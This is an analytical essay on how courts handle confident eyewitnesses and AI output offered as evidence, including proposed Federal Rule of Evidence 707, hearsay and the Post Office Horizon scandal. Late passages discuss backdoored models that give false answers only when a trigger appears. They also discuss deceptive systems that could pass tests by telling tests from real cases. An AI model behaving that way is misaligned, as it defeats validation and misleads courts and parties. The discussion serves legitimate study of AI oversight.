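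## What courts do about confident human witnesses, and whether it works

Some courtroom safeguards are meant to stop honest witnesses from becoming too sure, and others to stop jurors from trusting those witnesses too much. The oldest are meant to stop witnesses from lying.

### Certainty as a test of reliability

The U.S. constitutional test is meant to catch identifications that the police suggested to the witness. It comes from Neil v. Biggers (1972), in which a rape victim viewed lineups, single suspects and dozens of photographs over seven months without identifying anyone. Officers then walked one man past her, and she identified him, later testifying that she had no doubt. The Supreme Court allowed the identification and listed five factors for judges to consider: the witness's view of the culprit, her attention, the accuracy of her earlier description, her certainty when she made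 the identification, and the time since the crime.

Manson v. Brathwaite (1977) made these factors part of a two-step test, which the New Mexico Supreme Court describes in an opinion on NMOneSource. The judge first asks whether the police procedure was unnecessarily suggestive. If it was, the judge uses the factors to decide whether the identification is reliable enough for the jury to hear anyway. Many state courts adopted the same test.

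The police errors that the first step looks for can make an identification seem more reliable at the second. Feedback makes a witness more certain and leads her to overstate how good her view was and how closely she paid attention, and these are three of the five factors. Wells and Quinlivan made this criticism in 2009. Biggers asks how certain the witness was at the identification, which is a better time to measure certainty than at trial, but the judge may have only her later account of it, and Thompson's would have been wrong.

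The test doesn't apply unless the police arranged the suggestive circumstances. The leading case is Perry v. New Hampshire (2012), which Kevin Burke, then president of the American Judges Association, describes in Court Review. A neighbour looked out of a window and pointed to Barion Perry, whom officers had detained on suspicion of breaking into cars. The Supreme Court found no violation of Perry's rights because the officers had not arranged the identification. It said the Constitution protects defendants from unreliable evidence mainly by giving them the means to persuade the jury to discount it.

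A public comment in Utah Courts' *Utah Rules of Evidence* (2018) quoted that passage against a proposal to let judges exclude more identifications, but Utah adopted the rule. According to the Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in Utah*, judges may now exclude an identification that a jury could not reasonably rely on. They can consider whether the police used a suitable lineup administrator, fillers and warning, and whether they took a statement of the witness's confidence. The Utah Supreme Court (2020) made this rule the first step in deciding whether to admit an identification.

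Judges can also stop a witness from identifying the defendant in front of the jury, when her confidence is highest and least informative. In Massachusetts, a witness normally may not identify the defendant at trial unless she made an unequivocal identification earlier, and an appeals court there has held that 80% certainty is not unequivocal. Thompson's "I think this is the guy" might have failed that test, but no one reported it to the judge. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, would go further and prohibit all courtroom identifications, leaving the witness to describe what she saw at the scene and at the lineup.

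### Preventing false certainty at the police station

Lineup reforms try to prevent the problem instead of correcting for it later. The National Research Council (2014), the US Justice Department (2017) and the American Psychology-Law Society (2020) all recommend that the person showing the lineup not know either who the suspect is or which photograph the witness is looking at. All three also want the police to record the witness's confidence immediately. The Justice Department and the Society ask for at least five fillers. The Justice Department's policy binds its own agencies but not the local police, who handle most crimes.

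The footnotes to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Model Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification* (2026) cite an experiment on the first of these reforms. Greathouse and Kovera (2009) had students run photo lineups, and those who knew who the suspect was gave more cues that pressed witnesses to choose. Identifications of the suspect were twice as informative about guilt when the administrator didn't know who the suspect was. For example, if the odds of guilt were even before the lineup, and an identification multiplied them by 5 with an informed administrator and by 10 with an uninformed one, the chance of guilt would be 83% in the first case and 91% in the second.

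Recording the procedure helps in a different way, by giving jurors evidence they would otherwise lack. New Jersey Courts (2012) announced a rule on recording identifications, and the state now requires an electronic recording where feasible, preferably video. If the police cannot make one, they must write down the exact words as the witness and officer say them. New Jersey Courts' *Identification* (2020), the current instruction to jurors, explains that a recording preserves tone and gesture and can reveal feedback. Jurors may hold a missing record against the prosecution. A recording would have captured the detective repeating "think" back to Thompson as a question.

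*Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement* (Amendola, 2026) reports a national survey in which 84% of American police agencies said they collected a confidence statement from witnesses for photo lineups, and 72% for showups. The showup figure had fallen notably since a 2013 survey. More than half of the agencies were unaware that a witness's first statement of confidence strongly predicts accuracy, which may explain why some don't collect one.

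These percentages are self-reported by agencies, and practice can be worse. Amendola and colleagues looked for confidence statements in the files on real showups, and many files had no usable one. Amendola gives no figure for how many agencies keep the administrator from knowing which person is the suspect, though an officer's influence is harder to establish afterwards than the absence of a filler.

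The survey also shows that policies based on scientific findings can become outdated. About 61% of agencies show witnesses the photographs one at a time, which researchers once recommended but no longer do.

### What judges tell jurors about confidence

A judge can warn jurors about a confident witness after they have heard her testify. New Jersey's modern instruction came from State v. Henderson (2011), in which the state's supreme court reviewed the research on memory and asked for new wording. In its opinion, published by FindLaw, the court predicted that more focused instructions would reduce the need for expert witnesses.

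Wixted and Wells collected statements by courts in several other states, and Helm (2021) describes the English practice in *Evaluating witness testimony*. English judges give a Turnbull warning, named after the case that established it. The warning followed a 1976 committee report on wrongful convictions.

| Place | What courts say about confidence | Does it distinguish early from later confidence? |
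|---|---|---|
| New Jersey (2012, revised 2020) | It is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy" | Partly, in a separate warning about feedback |
| Massachusetts (2026) | People wrongly assume that it generally goes with accuracy | Yes, in a warning about certainty in court |
| Connecticut (2012) | Its correlation with accuracy is weak at best | No |
| Georgia (2005) | Judges should not list it among the factors for jurors to consider | No |
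| Utah (2012) | Judges should not list it among the factors for jurors to consider | No |
| England and Wales | A convincing witness may be mistaken | Depends on the judge's wording |

Courts in Georgia and Utah objected to instructions that told jurors to treat certainty as a sign of reliability. Removing that advice is an improvement, but it does not correct what jurors already believe. In the experiments, mock jurors gave confidence great weight without any judge suggesting it.

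Judges in England can also stop a case that depends on very weak identification evidence, but this safeguard relies on the judge recognising that the evidence is weak. Sam Hallam's murder trial went ahead, and he was convicted in 2005, largely on eyewitness testimony. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2012 and said that the identification evidence "was never very satisfactory".

The new Massachusetts instruction is shorter and plainer than the 2015 version, and it gives jurors more reasons for its advice. It tells them to be very careful with certainty expressed in court, especially if the witness was less confident when she first identified the person. But it also states: "Many of us assume, incorrectly, that witness confidence generally correlates with accuracy." That is misleading about a first, fair lineup, where the laboratory evidence shows that confidence and accuracy do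 correlate. The court is more cautious in its own footnote, where it says only that, as of 2024, researchers had not agreed on when the relation holds in real cases.

### Whether instructions make jurors better judges

A good warning should make jurors doubt mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones. John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, saw this in 1909, when the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg was telling lawyers how often eyewitnesses are mistaken. As the lawyer James Doyle recounts in Court Review, Wigmore replied that courts need to know which witnesses are wrong, and that they can't work that out from a general error rate.

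Much of the research on jury instructions has the same limitation. The most widely used American warning, known as Telfaire, dates from the 1970s and lists factors for jurors to consider, such as the witness's opportunity to see the culprit. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) describes an experiment by Greene in which the Telfaire warning nearly eliminated convictions, however good the identification was.

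Papailiou and colleagues then tested New Jersey's longer instruction. They showed 335 people a roughly 35-minute video of a trial for the murder of a shop cashier. The case depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version, the officer didn't know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might be absent and showed her eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew the suspect, gave no warning, showed five photographs and told her afterwards that she had chosen correctly. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a brief one based on Florida's, which says nothing about how memory fails.

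Two other experiments had better results. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written murder case, and some of the students first received a 24-slide lesson on judging eyewitness evidence. Helm gave 411 British adults a written case based on Hallam's. In the weak version, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other did so only after hearing his name from the first witness. Some participants first read a "training" direction that described experiments on false memory and explained how such memories arise.

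| Experiment | What jurors received | Convicted on strong identification | Convicted on weak identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No warning | 41% | 3% |
| Greene | Telfaire warning | 7% | 3% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Brief instruction | 26% | 23% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | About 30% | About 30% |
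| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides | 55% | 16% |
| Helm | No direction | 72% | 41% |
| Helm | Training direction | 73% | 24% |

The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half but barely changed the proportion that came from strong cases. If strong and weak cases were equally common, strong ones would make up 53% of convictions under the brief instruction and 57% under New Jersey's. Because the groups were small, the study could have missed an improvement of up to about 16 percentage points in the gap between conviction rates in strong and weak cases. But a second test, reported by Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017) in *Henderson Instructions*, had a similar result. The 468 adults who watched a simulated trial became more sceptical of eyewitnesses in general when given the instructions, but no better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak.

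A legal system that would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent might accept the added scepticism seen in New Jersey, since some of the convictions it prevents would have been wrong. But the system could get the same result by raising the standard of proof in every eyewitness case, without teaching jurors anything about memory.

Pawlenko's slides lowered convictions on weak evidence and raised them on strong evidence, as an instruction should. Helm's training direction lowered convictions only when the evidence was weak, although the difference between its effects on weak and strong cases fell just short of statistical significance. A shorter direction, which warned that a convincing witness may be wrong but gave no research or examples, did not significantly change verdicts.

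Helm offers two explanations for why ordinary warnings fail. First, jurors who are given only a conclusion, such as that confident witnesses can be mistaken, cannot tell whether it applies to the witness in front of them. Second, jurors build a story of the crime as they hear the evidence, and by the time they are warned at the end of the trial, they have already fitted the witness into that story. Participants in Helm's experiment read the directions before the evidence.

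Another explanation is that the two successful studies used short written cases, while Greene and Papailiou and colleagues used videos of trials. A reader who has just learned that witnesses can pick up a name from each other will easily notice signs of this in a one-page summary, but jurors may miss them among days of testimony. An experiment that used the training direction in a full-length trial could distinguish between these explanations.

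*Keep It Simple* varied how confident the witness was, which none of the four experiments in the table did. Its three experiments showed people photo lineups with statements of confidence made either right after the identification or much later in court. At first, people thought the suspect was more likely to be guilty when either kind of confidence was high. Part of the Henderson instruction reduced the influence of high confidence in court. Simple directions from an expert did even more to help people judge confidence by when the witness expressed it.

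Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) wrote instructions for judges on the same principle in *Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using "Reason-Based" Judicial Instructions*. The instructions briefly explain why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court and look to their confidence at the lineup instead. The Massachusetts court cites this work among its reasons for revising its own instruction, but admits in a footnote that it found no research suggesting that the new text will stop juries from relying too much on confidence.

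### What jurors lose by ignoring confidence

Wixted and Wells object that a blanket warning against confidence also covers the witness's first statement of confidence, which is the useful one. They imagine an innocent suspect identified by a witness who had a long look at the culprit in good light, was calm, saw no weapon, and viewed the lineup soon afterwards. Jurors who ignore confidence and check only the usual viewing conditions will find nothing wrong and may well convict. They won't know that the witness was unsure when she identified the suspect, or they will think it irrelevant.

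In the Houston robbery lineups, the estimated accuracy of suspect identifications averaged about 90% across all levels of confidence. A juror who ignored confidence would have to apply that figure to every witness. She would slightly underrate the confident witnesses and trust the hesitant ones, whose identifications were right only about 64% of the time, far too much.

Ignoring confidence expressed in court has almost no such disadvantage, because nearly every mistaken witness in the exoneration trials was certain by then, and presumably most accurate witnesses are too. The objection is therefore strong against wording like Connecticut's, which treats all confidence alike, but weak against instructions that discount only the confidence a witness expresses at trial. The objection also assumes that jurors can learn how confident the witness was at first, and that the lineup was fair enough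 for that initial confidence to be informative.

### Expert witnesses

A memory expert can explain more than a judge usually does and can answer questions about the particular case. Cotton's lawyer wanted one for that reason. English courts rarely allow expert testimony on an ordinary witness's memory, because they think jurors already understand the subject. Surveys suggest that jurors don't, at least when it comes to how memory changes after the event. Only about half of Helm's participants who received no direction agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen in another setting.

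Expert testimony has mostly had the same effect as instructions. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 experiments from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of them. Eight of the experiments could also show whether it helped jurors tell good identifications from bad ones, and it helped in only two. The result in *Keep It Simple* suggests that experts may be more effective if they give one short piece of advice instead of a lecture on memory. *Improving Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Confidence Inflation Using a Visual Aid*, a dissertation, found some support for a similar approach that combined a picture with a simple message about initial confidence.

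Experts can also be wrong about how much to trust confidence. According to the report behind New Jersey's instruction, "the experts unanimously agree" that confidence is not closely related to accuracy. Eight years after the state adopted that instruction, Berkowitz and colleagues criticised Wixted for telling a jury nearly the opposite.

### Oath, perjury and cross-examination

The Massachusetts instruction tells jurors to consider whether an eyewitness was trying to tell the truth and whether she might have made an honest mistake. Traditional trial safeguards mostly help jurors with the first question.

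An oath reminds a witness of her duty to tell the truth, and perjury law punishes her if she breaks it. Under the main federal perjury statute, it is a crime to wilfully swear to something important that she does not believe. A witness who is sincerely wrong therefore commits no crime, and the threat of punishment gives her no reason to hesitate. Thompson thought she had practically no chance of being wrong, so even a severe penalty would not have made her more cautious.

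Perjury law fits strategic confidence better but still leaves gaps. A witness who swears that she is certain while privately doubting it has made a false statement about her own mind. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence of what she believed, such as a recording of an earlier and less confident answer. A witness can also mislead without saying anything false. In Bronston v. United States (1973), a man who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account truthfully replied that his company had once had one, without mentioning that he had had one too. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness meant it to mislead, and that the questioning lawyer should have pressed him.

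The purpose of cross-examination is to press the witness. A lawyer can compare a lying witness's story with documents, other testimony and the witness's earlier statements, and can ask what the witness stands to gain. A false story is hard to keep consistent under such questioning, especially when the witness doesn't know what evidence the lawyer has.

An honest witness has no false story to protect, so she can admit that the street was dark, or that an officer congratulated her, and remain just as sure. Questions that test sincerity could only have shown that Thompson was sincere, and preparing for such questions can make a witness even more confident.

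Experiments provide little evidence that questioning exposes honest mistakes. Burke describes a mock trial by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in which 18% of jurors convicted without an eyewitness and 72% with one. When strong evidence discredited the eyewitness, 68% still convicted. That result seems extreme compared with experiments by Tenney and colleagues, in which a confident witness lost credibility after one exposed error. But in Lebensfeld and Smalarz's more direct test, cross-examination did not help viewers tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

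Cross-examination can still help if the lawyer has something to confront the witness with. A video of her first hesitation is probably best, since Douglass and Jones found that video influences jurors more than having her read the same words aloud.

### Experts who claim too much certainty

An eyewitness may tell an American jury that she is 100% sure, and no rule requires her to show that witnesses like her are usually right. Courts ask more of experts. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge may admit an expert's opinion only if it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these requirements.

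The amendment is meant partly to stop experts from overstating their conclusions. An expert with a sound method can still claim more than the method supports, for example by calling a match between two bullets certain even though examiners sometimes get such matches wrong. The official note to the amendment advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and so open to error, and advises judges to get an estimate, where possible, of how often the method fails.

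Rule 702 lets a judge compare an expert's stated confidence with measured accuracy, which neither the oath nor cross-examination requires anyone to do. Researchers can measure that accuracy because an expert uses the same method repeatedly, so they can test it on cases with known answers. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standard to some machine output.

Wixted testified in 2019 in a New York state court, where the federal rule did not apply, but the testimony shows how hard overstatement can be to catch. Wixted was qualified and the underlying research was real, so a judge could have limited the claim about the 91 exonerations only if someone in the courtroom knew how Garrett had counted them.

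## How courts and rule-makers treat AI output offered as evidence

In American courts, an expert witness who relies on an AI system has to satisfy the judge that the system is reliable, as with any other method. An ordinary witness who repeats a system's output may not have to, because no federal rule clearly requires anyone to show that the system was right more often than chance.

Courts seem to manage the first situation fairly well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal rules, gave two examples in its May 2026 meeting papers. One is Matter of Weber, a 2024 New York case about the handling of a trust, in which an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. He couldn't remember his prompt or say which sources Copilot had used or how it worked. The court entered the same prompt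 into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's numbers.

Copilot was also asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and answered that experts should always verify them. It would probably have given the same answer about a correct calculation, so the answer didn't help show whether these calculations were right. The changing figures were better evidence of unreliability, because at most one of them could be right.

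The other case, Jackson v. Nuvasive, in federal court in Delaware, concerned the value of eight patents. The expert had used two tools that score patents, one of them marketed as AI-powered. He couldn't explain how the first tool calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the second, but had given all its inputs equal weight without a reason. One input was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the court thought a dubious sign of value. Although the scores looked exact, nobody could connect them to what a patent was worth, and the court excluded his testimony.

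The law is much less clear when no expert testifies. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, gives a more likely example in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, where a facial recognition match reaches the jury through someone who only "pressed the button" and knows nothing about the software.

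Cross-examining the witness who reports an AI system's output would accomplish little. She can truthfully swear that the screen showed a 95% match, and she commits no perjury if the match is wrong. Her honesty may even help a deceptive system, since jurors who rightly believe her about what the screen showed may also believe that the match is correct.

### Why the rules for human speakers fit machines badly

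Hearsay law normally stops a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it was true, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But the federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person. As Furman's report explains, the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. One odd result is that an officer generally can't tell the jury that an absent colleague recognised the defendant, but may be able to tell them that a program did.

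Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, the subject of Coleman's article *Human Confrontation* (2026). In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert had violated this right by telling the jury what an absent analyst had found in a drug test. According to Furman, most lower courts that have considered the question now also forbid experts to rely on such reports. Courts have generally not treated machines as witnesses, however, so a defendant may have the right to question the author of a conclusion if a chemist wrote it but not if a program did. If the right were extended to machines, courts would have to decide whom the defendant should question. A programmer could describe how the system was built without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

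In *Machine Testimony*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that courts force machine output into categories made for other things. They treat it as hearsay, as a physical object, or as a method behind a human expert's opinion. She calls the result intellectually incoherent and thinks it leaves juries poorly equipped to judge whether to believe a machine. Her later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, extends the argument to every source whose flaws cross-examination can't expose, including animals and absent people.

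For example, a sniffer dog's handler can testify that the dog sat down beside a suitcase. A juror would also want to know how often the dog sits beside empty suitcases and whether the handler gave it a cue, which can be learned only from test records. Sabine Gless, a criminal law scholar in Basel, has examined a similar difficulty with cars that monitor their drivers. A car may record that its driver was drowsy before a crash, much as a passenger might observe, but a lawyer can't question the car. A chatbot can answer questions, but federal evidence law has no procedure for questioning one in front of a jury.

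### The proposed federal rule

The committee tried to close the gap by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. An earlier *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the rule's two-sentence text. The first sentence covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The second sentence exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments".

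Without Rule 707, the side offering machine output may need only to authenticate it, by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process gives accurate results. Under the rule, the judge would have to be persuaded that the method was more likely than not reliable before jurors heard about the output.

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

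The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. In a letter described in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the College argued that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should have to meet the same standard. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a specialist in legal technology, submitted a comment partly because so many others were negative. They thought the rule would help courts deal with problems that the existing rules don't handle well.

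Many critics thought "machine-generated" was far too broad because it might cover emails, faxes and copies of a phone's contents. Others called the draft premature or expected it to cause too many side disputes, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. It told the committee in May that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how lawyers present evidence.

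The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, supported the aim of the proposed federal rule on AI evidence but thought its wording would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). Other commenters similarly worried that a rule about AI evidence "without an expert witness" would show lawyers a way to do without one. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but her reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because a cautious lawyer who now hires an expert to be safe might stop if an official rule described the alternative.

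People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem to address so far. The Justice Department also considers it hypothetical. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already offer AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders are seeing such evidence. She was concerned about AI tools that infer patterns and relationships from a copy of a phone's data, which is the kind of work an expert would normally do. She did not object to software that simply makes the copy.

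Both sides may be describing the same courts accurately. Judges mostly write opinions about evidence when somebody objects to it, and a defence lawyer has little basis for objecting when no rule clearly applies. Published opinions are therefore a poor way to count evidence that was admitted without objection.

### The May 2026 redraft

The committee rewrote the rule in response to the comments.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
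|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out Rule 702's four requirements in full |
| Expert to show reliability | Not required by the text | Ordinarily required |
| Notice to the other side | Not required by the text | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |

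The committee considered three versions. The strictest would have required an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. Another would have required an expert to establish reliability in every case. The committee preferred the most flexible version, which usually requires an expert but lets the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances.

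That choice affects how well jurors can judge a program's stated confidence. Under the preferred version, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps only by affidavit, and the jury could then see the output with no expert there to explain it. A juror who saw "95% match" would have nobody to tell her how often the program is right when it reports that number. The strictest version would have required an expert who could explain this to testify at trial.

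The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it and a separate draft on deepfakes with technologists and practising lawyers, at a session set for 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the session's purpose as deciding whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to write them.

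The project now looks likely to stall. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and how to define AI. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day set for the October session, says that the proposed rule "did not survive its public comment period". This is true of the two-sentence text, but the committee was still studying its successor. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, so even a revival would not help soon.

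### What a judge might tell the jury

In November 2025 the committee tentatively added a passage to the draft rule's official note for judges, explaining how a machine differs from a human expert. Lawyers can cross-examine an expert, and jurors can weigh the testimony accordingly. Machine output is harder to challenge, even though the other side may bring its own data and experts. The committee therefore advised judges to consider warning jurors that such evidence is subject to error, and that they should not assume it is "reliable — or unreliable —" merely because a machine produced it.

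The committee kept the passage in the redraft but made two changes. It added that an opponent might discredit the output by showing that the system had contradicted itself, as lawyers can do with an absent human speaker. It also deleted the words "or unreliable".

The small deletion changes the instruction's purpose. The November wording told jurors not to let the source decide the matter either way, while the May wording warns only against believing too much. Jurors who heard the May version might trust all AI output a little less, including accurate output. They would then be more sceptical without being more sensitive to whether the output was accurate. New Jersey's long eyewitness instruction had that effect on mock jurors, and the May warning tells jurors what to conclude without explaining why. An experiment with AI evidence could still show that this warning works better.

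Neither version mentions confidence, so a juror who has been told that machines make mistakes still doesn't know how much weight to give a program's stated confidence of 99.9%. The passage is also in a note that only advises judges to "consider" giving the warning, so many juries might never hear it.

### A reliable method with an overstated answer

Rule 707 is about whether a method works, but a method can work well even if its output overstates how certain a result is. Suppose a voice-comparison program declares 1,000 matches in validation tests and 950 of them are correct. A judge might reasonably consider that error rate low and admit the next match. If the program prints "99.9% certain" beside every match, jurors will expect one mistake in 1,000 matches, although the tests found 50.

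An opponent could object under the fourth requirement, that the evidence reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 used the same requirement to try to restrain experts who overstate their conclusions, but the redraft's note doesn't make that connection. It suggests that judges consider whether the training data suit the case, whether the tests resembled the case, what records the system keeps, whether outsiders have evaluated it, and how much the opponent has learned about it. These are sensible factors, but none of them addresses whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

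Judges could close this gap without a new rule by asking for test results at each level of confidence, as eyewitness researchers do. Suppose the program labelled 800 matches strong, of which 792 were correct, and 200 weak, of which 158 were correct. Its strong matches would be 99% accurate and its weak ones 79%, and a judge could require that the jury hear those figures instead of the program's own. The figures would still need lowering if true matches were rarer in real cases than in the tests, just as a lineup identification is less likely to be correct when fewer suspects are guilty.

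The records the note mentions would also help, much as a video of the first identification helps with an eyewitness. Someone who wants a confident answer from a chatbot can rephrase the question until it gives one, then print only that answer. A complete log would include the earlier, less confident answers. The expert in Weber had no log, and the court had to run its own experiments.

Cases where nobody can explain how a system reached its answer are harder. The note says judges should usually exclude the output, but the side offering it may still get it admitted if an expert describes the system's training and shows through validation studies that it seldom errs. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in an article excerpted in the committee's papers, also argue that good testing can stand in for an explanation. They borrow a question from the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig,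 who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation.

Another reason to prefer the tests is that longer explanations can make readers more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at spotting wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found this in their experiments, and there is little reason to think that judges are immune. But Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy a court, and little independent evaluation of the AI programs already used in criminal justice.

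Testing can also miss a backdoored model, like those that Asad and colleagues studied, which gives false answers only when a message contains its trigger. If the validation questions lacked the trigger, the model would pass, and then answer falsely in a case where the trigger appeared. The note says that tests should resemble the case at hand, but that only helps if somebody knows which similarities matter.

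AI output can also seem more reliable than it is without any number or word expressing certainty. In Washington v. Puloka, a Washington State murder case, the defence offered a phone video that AI software had enhanced. Such software can add detail that the camera never recorded, and the added detail looks as sharp as the rest. The judge excluded the video in 2024. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), one consideration was that the video's depiction of events would capture the jury's attention.

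That reasoning addresses the problem of confidence more directly than anything in Rule 707. Judges can already exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and they can apply that test to part of an output. A judge could let jurors hear that a program found a match but exclude the "99.9%" figure. Quinn Emanuel complains that, without a uniform standard, courts improvise and may decide similar cases differently. A number would get this scrutiny only if a lawyer thought to challenge it.

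### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin would leave Rule 702 unchanged and expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI systems. An officer then couldn't repeat ChatGPT's conclusion in court, just as an officer can't repeat an absent neighbour's. Experts could still use AI tools if they showed that the tools were reliable. Hearsay law's many exceptions would also allow some AI statements to be admitted without an expert, and Bellin thinks these exceptions are surprisingly good at separating the AI evidence that juries should hear from the rest.

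An obvious objection to the plan concerns the hearsay exceptions, many of which rest on human psychology. For instance, a court may admit what a person blurted out in shock, on the theory that she had no time to invent a lie. The Haub Advocacy Blog, from Pace University's law school, argues that an AI system doesn't get startled, and that most other exceptions also assume a human speaker.

This would not defeat the proposal, because hearsay law also has a residual exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which doesn't depend on shock or impending death. But a judge applying that exception to a facial recognition match would presumably ask about error rates and test conditions, much as under Rule 707. The practical difference is that hearsay is inadmissible by default unless an exception applies, so a lawyer could object as soon as a witness began to repeat ChatGPT's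 output.

The proposal would be a blunt but useful way to deal with confidence, because a jury that never hears a statement can't be swayed by how sure it sounded. Hearsay law doesn't require the confidence of admitted statements to match their accuracy, but Rule 806 lets an opponent attack an absent speaker's credibility almost as if the speaker had testified, including with inconsistent statements. The Weber court did something similar when it entered the same prompt again and got a different figure. This kind of challenge is much easier to make against an AI system than against an absent person, because anyone with access to the system can ask it again.

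Repetition would expose a system that is guessing. It would not expose one that gives the same confident falsehood every time.

### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Once the opponent produces such evidence, the side relying on the machine has to prove that it worked. Until the end of the 1990s, a party offering a computer record in a criminal case had to show from the start that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, which left courts with the older presumption.

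In the British Post Office scandal, the accounting software Horizon reported shortfalls that many branch managers could not explain. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on its figures, and some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

Horizon was ordinary software that did not assess its own accuracy. Its figures were exact to the penny, which made them seem reliable, although nobody had tested whether they were. The presumption made this worse, because a branch manager needed evidence of a fault to challenge the figures, and the people who knew about the faults worked for the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

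An AI system would be even harder to challenge on those terms. An engineer with access to the code can trace a fault in accounting software, but a language model may give a false answer when nothing is broken in the ordinary sense. Presuming that the computer was "working properly" therefore gives a court very little reason to think its answer was true, and no reason to think it was as confident as it sounded. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how the law should treat computer records in criminal cases.

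## Trials of courtroom-style checks on AI systems

Suppose a bank sues a man over a loan guarantee he says he never signed. The bank shows an AI system the disputed signature and a genuine one, and the system reports that it is "certain" they match. The system may be right, honestly overconfident or deliberately misleading. The safeguards used for human witnesses could be adapted to check its report, and researchers have tried versions of several on language models.

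| Safeguard for a witness | Counterpart for an AI system | Does it work on a deceptive system? | Where the pairing comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording first confidence | Saving the answer and confidence from before any pushback | No | Inference |
| Uninformed lineup administrator | Asking without revealing the wanted answer | Only if the system can't work out which answer is wanted | Inference |
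| Cross-examination | Follow-up questions | Sometimes | Inference |
| Cross-examination | Debate between models | Sometimes | Debate researchers, who propose juries of judges |
| Penalty for perjury | Training that penalises confident errors | Only if lying gains the system less than the penalty | Inference |
| Penalty for perjury | Training to admit misconduct | Unknown outside training and tests | OpenAI researchers compare it to a tip line; the link to perjury is an inference |
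| Expert's track record | Error rates at each level of confidence | Only if the system can't tell tests from real cases | Proposed Rule 707 for the expert standard; inference for the rest |
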